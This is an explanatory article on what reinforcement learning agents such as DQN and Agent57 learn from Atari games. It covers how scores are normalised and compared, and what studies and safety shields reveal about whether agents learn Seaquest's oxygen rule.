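# What Atari games show about what reinforcement learning agents learn

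## What does a learning agent see and receive in an Atari game?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Video games suit this method because the score can serve as the reward. Since 2013, researchers have used games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, as a standard test for new agents.

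Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, on seven games and reported in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it beat an expert human player in three. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that DQN performed at more than 75 percent of a professional player's level in more than half of 49 games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, success in 57 games followed in 2020.

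A high score doesn't show what an agent has learned about the game. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that blows up if its oxygen runs out. A person surfaces in time because she knows about the oxygen. An agent might do the same, or it might have a habit that happens to bring the submarine up often enough. To tell which, we first need to know the agent's inputs and outputs.

### The software that runs the games

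Nearly all of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built it on top of Stella, an open-source program that imitates the Atari console (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The ALE passes joystick commands to the game and returns the screen, the change in score and a signal when the game ends.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, meaning one program's ability to do well at many tasks without being tailored to any of them. Commercial games suited this purpose because they differ greatly from one another and present problems that people find interesting. Independent designers also made them, so researchers cannot shape the test to suit a favourite method. The console is very simple, with 128 bytes of working memory and cartridges that typically hold 2 to 4 kilobytes of code. A modern computer can run the games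 at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times their normal speed, which matters for agents that need millions of frames of practice.

### One decision, step by step

The console draws 60 frames a second, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours. In the 2013 version of DQN, the software turned each frame it used into shades of grey, shrank it and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covered the playing area. The network's entire input was the last four of these squares stacked together, a total of 28,224 brightness values.

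DQN receives four consecutive pictures stacked together because a single picture does not show which way a ball or a torpedo is moving. With the usual settings, the four pictures cover roughly a quarter of a second of play. DQN has no other memory, so it cannot base a move on anything the screen has not shown in that time.

The software also skips frames. Each action the agent chooses is repeated for four frames before it chooses again, so it makes 15 decisions per second of play. This saves computation but can hide objects. With a skip of four, the lasers in Space Invaders became invisible because they blink at a matching rate, so Mnih and colleagues used a skip of three for that game alone. Many Atari games draw some objects only on every other frame. On an old television, the glow of the tube covered the gaps. Later agents merge two successive frames into one to get the same effect, as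 Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

The agent can choose from at most 18 actions. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, which makes nine combinations, and the player can press the button or not in each. Seaquest uses all 18 actions. In Breakout, where the player slides a paddle sideways to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, most of the 18 do nothing, and the ALE can offer the agent a shorter list.

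DQN's network produces one number for every available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest number. It sometimes acts at random instead, because otherwise it would never learn what the neglected actions do. In the 2013 experiments, the share of random moves fell from 100 percent to 10 percent over the first million frames and stayed there. The current ALE also adds randomness. By default, it repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. This setting, called sticky actions, makes memorised sequences fail.

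Finally, the agent receives a reward, which is the change in score since the previous step. In *Seaquest*, a shark or an enemy submarine is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50, according to the game's page in the Farama Foundation's current ALE documentation. The reward is zero at most steps, including when the agent's submarine blows up. The explosion therefore lowers the agent's total reward only through the points it can no longer earn.

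Some researchers end the training episode whenever the agent loses a life, which makes losing a life worse for the agent because no further reward can follow. Machado and colleagues advise against this because it uses game-specific knowledge and because earlier work found that it can lower performance.

### Return, discounting and value

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Atari agents almost always count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

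$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the agent makes 15 decisions a second. A reward of 1 that arrives 10 steps from now, after two thirds of a second, adds 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 0.90, to the return. The same reward 1,000 steps from now, after 67 seconds, adds about 0.00004, which is some 21,000 times less. With γ at 0.999, the later reward would still add about 0.37, so a small change in γ determines whether the agent has any reason to prepare for something a minute ahead.

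Researchers judge the finished agent by its undiscounted score. Machado and colleagues note that agents nevertheless tend to score better when they train on discounted reward, which discourages them from putting off points. The drawback is that discounting gives less weight to points that come late. In 2013 DQN averaged 1,705 points in Seaquest, against 28,010 for the human expert. Mnih and colleagues attribute its weakness in Seaquest, Q*bert and Space Invaders to the need for strategies that extend over long stretches of time. Their comparison does not show that the discount factor caused the gap, since exploration and the agent's short memory could also explain it.

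A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it sees. A *value estimate* is its prediction of the return from a given situation. For each action a, DQN predicts the return from taking that action in situation s and then playing as well as it can from then on, written Q(s, a). Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

### How DQN learns

At the start the network's weights are random and so are its estimates. Training rests on a consistency requirement. The estimate for an action should equal the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. When the two sides disagree, DQN shifts its weights to bring the estimate closer to the other side:

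$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s', a') - Q(s, a)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s, a)$$

Here θ is the weights, s′ is the next situation and a′ is an action available in it. The expression in brackets is the error. The final term gives the direction to move each weight to raise the estimate, and α sets the size of the move. The mark over the first Q indicates a second copy of the network, which the 2015 version of DQN updates less often so that the target does not shift at every step.

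Suppose a submarine has just fired at a shark and no points have arrived yet. The network estimated the value of firing at 0.50, and its highest estimate for any action in the new situation is 0.80. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.792. The error is 0.292, so the estimate for firing in the earlier situation goes up a little. After many such corrections, value spreads backwards from the moment when points appear to the moments that lead up to it.

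Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's value estimate over 30 frames of Seaquest. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared on the left, peaked just before the torpedo hit it, and then fell back to about its earlier level. The network had evidently learned a regularity linking enemies, torpedoes and points. This is about the easiest regularity to learn in the game, because the points arrive within a second or so.

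DQN stores its most recent experiences (a million frames in 2013) and trains on small random samples of them rather than learning from them in order. This method is called experience replay. Without it, DQN would train on successive frames, which look almost alike, and an agent that currently prefers to go left would train mostly on the left-hand side of the screen. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance dropped severely when the team switched replay off.

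DQN alters the reward before any of this arithmetic takes place, using a method called reward clipping. Scores in different games run on very different scales, and Mnih and colleagues wanted the same settings to work everywhere, so during training they turned every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. In Seaquest, the value of a rescued diver can rise to 1,000 points while a shark is worth 20, but after clipping both rewards become +1. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. The *Atari* page for EnvPool, a newer package for running such games, still lists reward clipping among its standard options, along with frame skipping and image resizing.

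### What nobody tells the agent

Kumaran and Hassabis point out that a person who sits down to play Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. DQN has only the pixels, the controls and the score. It never receives the manual, which usually explains the scoring rules. It also receives the actions only as numbers. Action 1 is the fire button, but the agent has to learn by trying it that it launches a torpedo in one game and serves a ball in another. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, Breakout stays frozen at the start and after every lost life until the player presses that button, so an agent that never finds the right action can wait there forever.

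The agent also receives no list of objects. A shark, a diver and a patch of water are all just brightness values, and nothing marks which pixels move together as one object. Score displays and gauges come in the same form. In Atari's version of Pong, for example, the screen shows both players' scores along with the ball and the paddles, and no label separates the digits from the game. The network must work out which pixels matter, and sometimes very few do. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives the example of the diver indicator in Seaquest, a few pixels that show whether the submarine has a diver on board. Surfacing with a diver refills the air, but the player loses a life by surfacing without one, so two almost identical screens can call for opposite moves.

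The agent receives a reward based on points but is not told the aim of the game. When scoring points diverges from what the designer intended, training favors behavior that scores points.

Some other models that play Atari games are given more information than DQN. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses the ALE to test vision-language models, large models that take in both text and images. The prompt states the game's objective and what each action does. When such a model follows a rule, it may be acting on an instruction, whereas DQN can only have learned the rule from the link between pixels, actions and points.

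### Three meanings of "the agent has learned the rule"

The rule that a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out gives the agent no reward of its own at the moment when it matters most. To say that an agent has learned such a rule can mean three different things:

- It *behaves* as the rule requires. The submarine comes up before the oxygen is gone.
- Its network *represents* the facts on which the rule depends. Somewhere in the network's activity there is information about how much oxygen is left and whether a diver is on board.
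- Its behaviour *adjusts* correctly when those facts change. With less oxygen than usual the submarine comes up earlier, and with a full tank it stays down.

Correct behaviour is the easiest evidence to observe, but it is the weakest evidence of what an agent has learned. Without sticky actions or some other source of chance, an Atari game unfolds the same way every time the player makes the same moves. Machado and colleagues note that an agent can then score well by memorising a sequence of actions. Such an agent would surface on schedule even without seeing the screen, so its behaviour would fit the oxygen rule perfectly even though it held no information about oxygen.

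Evidence of what a network represents has to come from inside it. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activity of DQN's last hidden layer in 120,000 game situations, arranged the situations on a map by similarity, and coloured the map by facts such as the player's position and the number of lives. They concluded that DQN learns an internal model of the game without being trained to. The orderly map is good evidence that the network's groupings of situations correspond to those facts. It doesn't show whether a given fact also affects the choice of action, because a network can carry information that its output hardly uses.

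Adjustment connects the two, and testing it requires an experiment in which the researcher changes only the oxygen level and watches what the agent does. The agent's behaviour has to change in the way the rule requires, across a range of oxygen levels, including some that were rare in training. An agent that just behaves erratically whenever the gauge looks unfamiliar is sensitive to the gauge but has not learned what the gauge is for.

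## What does a game score measure?

Most published results on Atari agents are average scores over many games. Raw scores can't be meaningfully compared across games. For example, 10,000 points is a poor score for a person playing Seaquest, but it is impossible in Pong, where a match ends at 21. Researchers therefore convert each score to a common scale, and whether an agent counts as superhuman can depend on the scale they choose.

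### The human-normalised score

The usual scale puts random play at 0 and a human reference at 100 percent:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained an agent called Rainbow-IQN, which combines DQN with several later improvements. They trained it for 200 million frames per game, or nearly 39 days of continuous play.

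| | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 243 | 136 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 6,091 | 7,385 |
| Usual human reference | 6,952 | 1,669 |
| Human world record | 290,090 | 621,535 |

In Ms. Pac-Man the agent beats random play by 5,848 points and the human reference beats it by 6,709, so the agent's normalised score, the first margin divided by the second, is 87 percent. In Space Invaders the margins are 7,249 and 1,533 points, which gives 473 percent. By this measure, the agent looks slightly worse than a person at Ms. Pac-Man and almost five times as good at Space Invaders.

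If the world record replaces the usual human reference, the agent gets 2.0 percent in Ms. Pac-Man and 1.2 percent in Space Invaders. This reverses the order of the two games, since the agent does better in Space Invaders under the usual reference, even though its play hasn't changed.

### Which human?

"Human" in these comparisons means the games tester DeepMind employed for its 2015 DQN paper, as Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. Researchers disagree on how good this human reference is. Toromanoff and colleagues call it a beginner's level. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) treats it as average human performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) takes its human scores from Badia's team and calls them expert scores.

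The human scores used for comparison also vary. In Seaquest, the 2013 DQN paper compared its agent with a human expert who scored 28,010. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human score of 42,054.7 for the same game, about 50 percent higher. An agent that scored 35,000 would be superhuman by the first figure but not by the second. The world record is 999,999, the highest six-digit number. With the score from random play subtracted from every figure, DQN's 2013 score of 1,705 is 5.8 percent of the earlier human score, 3.9 percent of the later one and 0.16 percent of the record.

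Reaching 100 percent is also much harder in some games than in others. In Skiing, the human reference is −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272, so perfect play would earn only about 108 percent. In Video Pinball, the human reference is 17,668 and the record is over 89 million. Random play earns 15,721, so an agent can pass 100 percent with very little skill.

Toromanoff and colleagues took world records for 58 games from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks them. On the usual human-normalised scale, the records have a median of about 4,400 percent. The median for Rainbow, the leading agent they tested, was about 200 percent. On a scale where the world record is 100 percent, Rainbow-IQN's median was 3.1 percent. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four later agents with medians between about 25 and 51 percent on this scale, after training on 200 million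 to 10 billion frames.

A world record is a demanding standard because it is the best score among many devoted players, often reached after several hours of play. Most researchers stop an agent's game after 30 minutes, and some after five. In an easy game where the agent never dies, such as Atlantis, the score depends mainly on the time allowed. But in a typical game, the time limit explains little of the gap between the agent and the record. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow-IQN's median rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 percent. The mean rose from 20 to 31 percent because the agent could keep playing indefinitely in a few games.

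Even the final score can be a misleading measure of how well an agent played. In Asterix, the software sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million, which resets the total to zero. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent playing almost perfectly could therefore finish with any total between zero and a million, so a weaker agent could end with a higher score.

### Turning 57 scores into one

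Most papers test agents on a set of 57 games and then summarise the results in one number. The options are:

- The *mean* adds up the normalised scores and divides by 57. A single enormous score can dominate it. When Toromanoff and colleagues put the world records on the usual human scale, the mean was 99,300 percent, and about 85 percent of that came from Video Pinball alone.
- The *median* is the score in the middle when the games are in order, the 29th of 57. It ignores extremes, but an agent could drop to zero in all 28 of its worst games without changing it.
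- The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median does and still resists extremes. It also leaves out the games in which an agent learned nothing, provided that they make up less than a quarter of the set.
- The *capped mean* counts any score above 100 percent as 100 and any score below 0 as 0. An agent cannot use a huge score in one game to make up for failure in another.

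The choice matters for the best-known agents. Badia and colleagues compared their agent, Agent57, with two earlier DeepMind agents: R2D2, which has a form of memory, and MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game. All figures except those in the first row are percentages on the usual human scale.

| | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 52 | 51 |
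| Capped mean | 100.0 | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Mean | 4,766 | 4,622 | 5,662 |
| Median | 1,933 | 1,936 | 2,382 |
| 5th percentile | 116.7 | 50.3 | 0.03 |

MuZero ranks first on the mean and median but last on the capped mean. Its score of 27,469 percent in Beam Rider alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean, but it did no better than random play in Venture. Agent57 is the better choice for someone who wants an agent that copes with every game, although MuZero has the higher typical score.

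*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of ranking agents. It used the Agent57 paper's published scores for eight players in 57 games, including a human and a random player. In each of 10,000 rounds, a ranking method received simulated scores for two of the players in one game and then ranked all eight. Averaged over the rounds, ranking by average score put 26 percent of the pairs of players in the wrong order. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players from wins and losses, got about 1 percent wrong. A newer method that also uses only who beat whom did slightly better.

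Plain averaging had been among the best methods on artificial data, where scores in every game had the same range and amount of noise. Atari scores are far less regular. Averaging probably failed on them because one agent's huge score squeezes the others together at the bottom of the scale, even after rescaling.

But the result depends on what counts as the right order. There is no independent fact about which agent is best, so Lanctot and colleagues used the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 rankings from individual games. That standard favours methods that count wins rather than add up points. Any overall ranking also loses information about individual games. The eight players in their data form 28 pairs, and in 15 of the 57 games at least eight of those pairs were in the opposite order from the overall ranking.

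The choice of games can have the same effect. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of games, training each agent five times, and found that which agent ranked higher could depend on the subset. Many papers use a subset to save computing time, and the subset varies between papers.

### Why a few training runs can mislead

Two agents trained by the same method on the same game can end up with different scores, because each starts with different random weights and tries different random moves. If a researcher uses two equally good methods to train three agents each on a game, there is a one in ten chance that all three agents from one method will beat all three from the other. Over 57 games, luck alone would produce about five or six of these apparent clean wins.

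Testing the finished agents for longer gives a more precise score for those agents, but it doesn't show how a fourth training run would have turned out. More training runs do help. With five runs of each method, luck produces a clean win in fewer than one game in a hundred.

Researchers do few runs because training takes so much computing time. Toromanoff and colleagues needed almost a week on one graphics processor to train one agent on one game, and about a year of processor time for the full set. They therefore trained each method once on most games and five times on 14 of them. The methods differed very clearly in Asteroids, where Rainbow-IQN learned to play on indefinitely in all five runs and Rainbow in none. The difference in their overall medians, 3.1 percent of the record scale for Rainbow-IQN and 2.8 percent for Rainbow, is less certain, because medians on the 14 repeated games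 had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points between runs.

Recent papers usually give a range as well as a single figure. Blüml and colleagues, for example, tested agents from three training runs of each method, most of which they took from public repositories. They reported interquartile means with 95 percent confidence intervals, as Agarwal and colleagues recommended in 2021. A common way to calculate such an interval is to draw a random sample from the available runs many times, allowing repeats, and recompute the interquartile mean each time. The interval is the range that contains 95 percent of the results. It is rough here because there are only three runs per game to draw from.

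Reporting the best score reached during training biases results upward, because a score that fluctuates will sometimes be high by chance. Toromanoff and colleagues avoided this by averaging 100 consecutive games at points in training they had fixed in advance. Tuning can also change how methods compare. Castro recalls that a method called SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow when both had only about two hours of practice, until other researchers adjusted Rainbow's settings for short training and found it much stronger.

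### Scores from memorised moves

Without added randomness, the same moves in an Atari game always produce the same result, and an algorithm known as the Brute exploits this. It records the action sequences it has tried and the points each one earned, then tries to improve on the highest-scoring one. It doesn't need to recognise objects on the screen, so its score mostly measures how long it has searched.

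Researchers have tried three remedies:

- *Random no-op starts.* The agent does nothing for a random number of steps, usually between 0 and 30, before it begins to play. DeepMind introduced this in 2015. It creates at most 31 different openings, and after the opening the game is as predictable as before, so a program could in principle memorise a sequence for each.
- *Human starts.* The agent takes over from positions that people reached in recorded games. This gives more varied openings but requires a collection of human play, and once again nothing random happens afterwards.
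- *Sticky actions.* These keep the game unpredictable throughout. With the usual repeat probability of 0.25, the chance that ten changes of action in a row all take effect on time is 0.75 to the power of 10, or about 6 percent. For 20 changes it is 0.3 percent. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong, and the agent needs to respond to what is on the screen.

Machado and colleagues found that sticky actions, which they proposed, sharply lowered the scores of an algorithm that relied on memorised sequences but did not hurt DQN's scores. This is good evidence that DQN did not get its scores by replaying memorised moves.

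Stricter rules still lowered the score of a later agent, Rainbow. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 actions available and no signal for the loss of a life. Its median score fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent of the record scale, a drop almost as large as the 1.8-point gap they found between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same rules. They made the three changes together, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from sticky actions.

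Sticky actions rule out only the simplest explanation for a high score, which is that the agent memorized a sequence of actions. The agent may still be reacting to the wrong thing on the screen.

### What Agent57 achieved

Agent57 was the first learning agent to exceed the human reference in all 57 games. Its learning method adjusts how much the agent explores and how far ahead it counts rewards. Badia and colleagues used the same algorithm and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each. The result shows that one learning method can master all 57 games, but it doesn't show that one trained agent can play them all.

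The amount of practice Agent57 needed varied widely between games. It passed the human reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of continuous play, but Skiing took 78 billion frames, or 41 years. Badia and colleagues averaged the scores of six training runs per game and reported the peak of that average during training. This is a reasonable way to show what level the method can reach, but it gives somewhat higher scores than measuring at a fixed time.

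Before this milestone, agents had long done very well in most games and learned nothing in a few. The new agent's 5th percentile score was 117 percent, so even its weak games were above the human reference. But Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the reference may underestimate what people can do, and that all current algorithms were far from optimal play in some games. "Superhuman in all 57 games" therefore means better than one set of human scores, which ranges from nearly perfect in Skiing to barely above random in Video Pinball.

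### Is Atari still useful as a test?

Agents have beaten the human reference score in every game, so many researchers consider the benchmark saturated, meaning that further gains in score are hard to get and not very interesting. Castro argues that they should keep using it to study why a learning method works and whether it will work on another problem, because people need to know these things and don't need a better Atari player. Atari games suit such research because reviewers know them well and because researchers did not design them.

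Castro's strongest evidence is that scores depend heavily on details that papers often leave out. In his experiments, DQN's performance could change greatly with the number of frames it sees at once, the set of actions available to it, and whether a training episode ends when the agent loses a life. Two popular software packages end the episode at that point by default, and two others do not. Two teams can therefore report scores for the same algorithm in the same game after giving it different tasks. He recommends stating all these settings, tuning a method on one set of games and testing it on another, and studying results game by game instead of ranking agents by a single total.

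There is still a good case for keeping scores central, because any player can get one, whether it is a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a person. Methods that examine the inside of a network apply less widely, since a measurement designed for one kind of network may have no counterpart in another. Castro accepts part of this argument, saying that undiscounted scores are effective for comparing algorithms, including those that train with different discount factors. Toromanoff and colleagues responded to unreliable scores by proposing stricter common rules for producing them.

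Castro's own experiments also rely on scores. He changes one setting, keeps the rest the same and compares the results in each game. These comparisons can help explain an agent's behaviour because the researcher knows what caused the difference. A high score on the original game does not show what caused it. The overall scores of agents trained with sticky actions fell sharply when Blüml and colleagues tested them on altered games, most of which were simpler than the originals.

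## Do agents learn that a submarine must refill its oxygen in Seaquest?

Some agents learn to refill the oxygen and others don't. One DQN refilled its tank only if it happened to have picked up a diver, and another usually died of suffocation. Agents that score close to a million points must have refilled many times, although they may have surfaced for a reason other than needing oxygen.

### The rules

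The submarine's oxygen drains at a constant rate, and a bar on the screen shows how much is left. When the bar is empty, the submarine blows up and the player loses a life. The only way to refill the tank is to surface, and the result depends on how many divers are on board:

| Divers on board | What happens at the surface |
|---|---|
| None | The player loses a life |
| One to five | The tank refills and one diver leaves, but the player gets no points |
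| Six | The tank refills, and the player gets points for the divers and a bonus for the oxygen left |

A submarine carrying one diver can therefore surface to refill its oxygen, but it loses that diver and has to find another before the next refill. Surfacing also makes the enemies faster and more numerous.

According to the Farama Foundation, the player starts with one submarine and three in reserve, and gets another for every 10,000 points. Each time the player delivers six divers, enemies become worth 10 more points each, up to 90, and divers become worth 50 more each, up to 1,000.

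Published accounts of the rules differ. The Farama page says that a player who surfaces with fewer than six divers loses a diver, but it doesn't mention that surfacing with none loses a life. Zahavy and colleagues include that rule. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) says that surfacing with any diver on board earns points, but the player earns those points only with six.

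The oxygen rule is harder to follow because a player also loses a life if she surfaces without a diver. If she is almost out of oxygen and has no diver, she loses a life whether she stays down or surfaces. She therefore has to know to pick up a diver earlier, as well as when to surface.

### Why the rule is hard to learn from points

Shooting a shark earns points within a second or so, but refilling oxygen with fewer than six divers aboard earns none. The refill's only benefit is keeping the submarine alive to shoot more sharks later. An agent can learn this benefit only if value spreads backwards from those later points to the refill, and from the refill to the moment it picked up the diver.

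Discounting makes the last step especially hard. Suppose the submarine picks up a diver when it has 30 seconds of oxygen left. If it has no chance of collecting six divers, this one makes no difference to its reward until those 30 seconds are over. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a point 30 seconds away counts for only about 1 percent as much as an immediate one. When five seconds of oxygen remain, a point that arrives just after the tank would have run out counts for 47 percent. DQN therefore has a good reason to surface if it is low on oxygen and already has a diver, but very little reason to fetch a diver in advance.

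Divers also earn points, but only after the submarine has collected six and taken them to the surface. Zahavy and colleagues give this delay and reward clipping as two of the reasons why Seaquest is hard for DQN. The first full load is worth 300 points before the oxygen bonus, as much as 15 sharks. After clipping, DQN receives only as much reward as for one shark if the points arrive in a single step, or six sharks if they arrive separately for each diver.

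The agent also has to discover the refill by chance. Six of its 18 actions move the submarine up and six move it down, so random play doesn't tend to bring it to the surface. An untrained agent that reaches the surface will often have no diver aboard and lose a life. The agent could easily learn from this that the surface is dangerous, which is true unless the diver indicator, only a few pixels in size, shows a diver.

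The few pixels that show the oxygen level are also hard for the network to learn from. Neural networks usually learn quickly when similar images call for similar actions, but here two screens that differ only in those pixels can call for different actions.

### Inside a DQN that scored about 5,000 points

The most detailed look at what a network learned about oxygen comes from Zahavy and colleagues. Their DQN scored about 5,000 points in Seaquest, and they put human experts at about 100,000. Their map of 120,000 game situations shows which ones the network treats as alike. They made and read it in five steps:

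1. They let the trained agent play and stored the activity of the network's last hidden layer, which consists of 512 numbers, for each situation.
2. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. They applied t-SNE, a method that places the situations on a flat map so that those with similar activity end up close together.
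4. They extracted facts about each situation from the screen, including the oxygen level, the number of divers on board and the submarine's position, and coloured the map by each fact in turn.
5. They followed the agent's path from one cluster of points to the next to see what it did in each.

The last hidden layer is a sensible place to look because the network computes its value estimates directly from it. A t-SNE map is reliable mainly for showing which points are neighbours, and the distance between two clusters means little.

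The map divided the situations mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver, which is good evidence that the network had detected both. The diver indicator is so small that it would barely affect a comparison of raw pictures, so the network must have magnified the difference.

The agent's behaviour also depended on whether it had a diver. If it did, it kept shooting until the oxygen reached a critical level, then surfaced to refill. It sometimes surfaced too early, with usable oxygen left. If it had no diver, it rose as the oxygen fell but stopped just below the surface, where it kept shooting enemies and didn't try to collect a diver. The agent had learned not to surface without one, but under the game's rules, waiting below the surface only delays the loss of a life.

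The agent's value estimates suggest why. They rose and fell with the amount of oxygen left and the number of enemies on the screen, but did not rise when the agent had a diver on board, had one within reach, or was close to a refill. The agent never explored the bottom of the screen and never carried more than two divers, so it never received the points for delivering six. It sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

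This is roughly what we would expect from discounting. The agent learned the part of the rule that brings reward within a few seconds but not the part that requires preparation. But Zahavy and colleagues didn't vary the discount factor, so clipping or too little exploration could also be responsible.

The evidence also comes from one agent, and the researchers interpreted many of the clusters by eye. They observed normal play without changing the oxygen bar. Oxygen usually runs low after a long time under water, so the agent could have responded to the time elapsed rather than to the bar. The bar flickers when oxygen is low, and this was visible in two of the clusters. That makes the bar a likely cue but doesn't prove that the agent used it.

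### An agent that suffocated

A less thoroughly trained agent did much worse. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) looked for situations in which an agent rates a particular action highly. Such situations might be rare in real play, so they built a program to generate them.

The researchers first trained a network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each screen into 100 numbers and redraw it from them. Networks of this type tend to blur small details such as a ball, so the training gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that most affected the agent. It also penalised redrawn screens that changed the agent's output. The researchers could then adjust the 100 numbers step by step to maximise the agent's estimate for a chosen action, and look at the resulting picture.

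In Seaquest, many of the pictures for each action showed a low or very low oxygen bar. But "up" is the only sensible action when the submarine is about to run out of oxygen, so Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the agent had not understood the importance of surfacing.

The pictures alone are fairly weak evidence that the agent ignores the oxygen bar. If it does, the search will not push the bar up or down, and the bar will look however it usually looks in the 10,000 training frames. Low oxygen under every action therefore fits an agent that ignores the bar, but it might also reflect how often the bar was low in those frames. The follow-up is more convincing, because Rupprecht and colleagues watched the agent play several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

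We can't judge DQN in general from this result. The agent used a variant called double DQN and trained for two million steps. At four frames a step, that is 8 million frames, a twenty-fifth of the 200 million that Toromanoff and colleagues used. Its discount factor was 0.95, which is very low for this game. At 15 decisions a second, a point earned five seconds later would count for 2 percent of its value, and one earned ten seconds later for 0.05 percent. Even a perfect learner with these settings would have almost no reason to start a long trip to the surface.

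Rupprecht and colleagues also examined a Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, a method that adjusts the policy directly. They searched for situations in which the agent's best and worst options were far apart. The resulting pictures showed low oxygen or nearby enemies, so this agent does seem to have treated low oxygen as a moment when its choice mattered. The pictures don't show whether it chose to surface.

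### Writing the rule into the program

Designers who know the rule can enforce it before an agent learns it by adding a *shield*. This separate program checks the agent's actions and blocks those that would break a written rule.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 rules for about 30 Atari games and tested seven trained agents on them, starting each game from 30 different positions. Every agent broke 24 of the rules at least once, including one in Assault, a shooting game in which the player's gun overheats if she fires too often. This rule closely resembles the oxygen rule in Seaquest. In both games, a bar on the screen shows the danger, and the player loses a life by ignoring it. The Assault rule is easier to follow, since the player only has to stop firing.

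Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a shield for a DQN playing Seaquest. It enforced two rules:

- The submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out.
- The submarine must not surface if it has enough oxygen but no diver.

To build a shield, designers supply the rules and a simplified model of how the game can change. A program then finds the situations in which the agent can still keep the rules whatever happens next, and the shield blocks any action that would lead outside them. If a submarine needs three seconds to reach the surface, the shield must send it up while at least three seconds of oxygen remain.

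The shielded agent never broke either rule, and it scored about the same as it did without the shield. This result doesn't show whether the agent had learned the rules. The shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game's software, while the agent saw only the screen, so the agent could have followed both rules without having learned anything about oxygen.

Preventing suffocation did not raise the score, possibly because the shield's rules make the submarine surface when its oxygen is nearly gone, even if it has no diver aboard. In Seaquest, surfacing without a diver loses a life anyway. The shield doesn't make the submarine pick up a diver first.

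Goodall and Belardinelli wrote a more detailed version:

$$\big(\text{surface} \Rightarrow (\text{diver} \wedge \text{low}) \vee \text{very low} \vee \text{six divers}\big) \wedge \neg\,\text{empty} \wedge \neg\,\text{hit}$$

The submarine may surface only if it has a diver and less than 16 units of oxygen, if it has less than 4 units with or without a diver, or if it has six divers. It must also never run out of oxygen or get hit. Some of these requirements are advice on good play. For example, the game allows a player to surface with one diver and a nearly full tank, but Goodall and Belardinelli count this as a violation because it makes the game harder for no benefit.

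Instead of a hand-written model of the game, the shield uses DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model to predict what the game will do next. Before each action, the shield generates 512 short continuations with this model and adds a learned estimate of later danger, which lets it look about two seconds ahead. If fewer than 99 percent of the continuations look safe, a second policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

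With the shield, violations during training fell from 15,697 to 4,889, and the best score in a single game fell from 11,400 to 7,040. Both comparisons use only one training run of 40 million frames with the shield and one without it, so the difference in score could be luck. The violations also include hits by enemies, so the count doesn't show how much of the improvement concerned oxygen. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove limits on the risk of breaking a rule, but for agents that rely on a learned world model, those limits hold only if its predictions are well calibrated.

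Giacobbe and colleagues avoided this problem by trying out future moves in the game software itself. Their shield checked up to five steps ahead, which was enough to fix simple failures such as the overheating gun. With 18 actions, five steps allow about 1.9 million sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by 18. A shield that checks only five steps ahead would detect the danger too late for a submarine deep under water to reach the surface.

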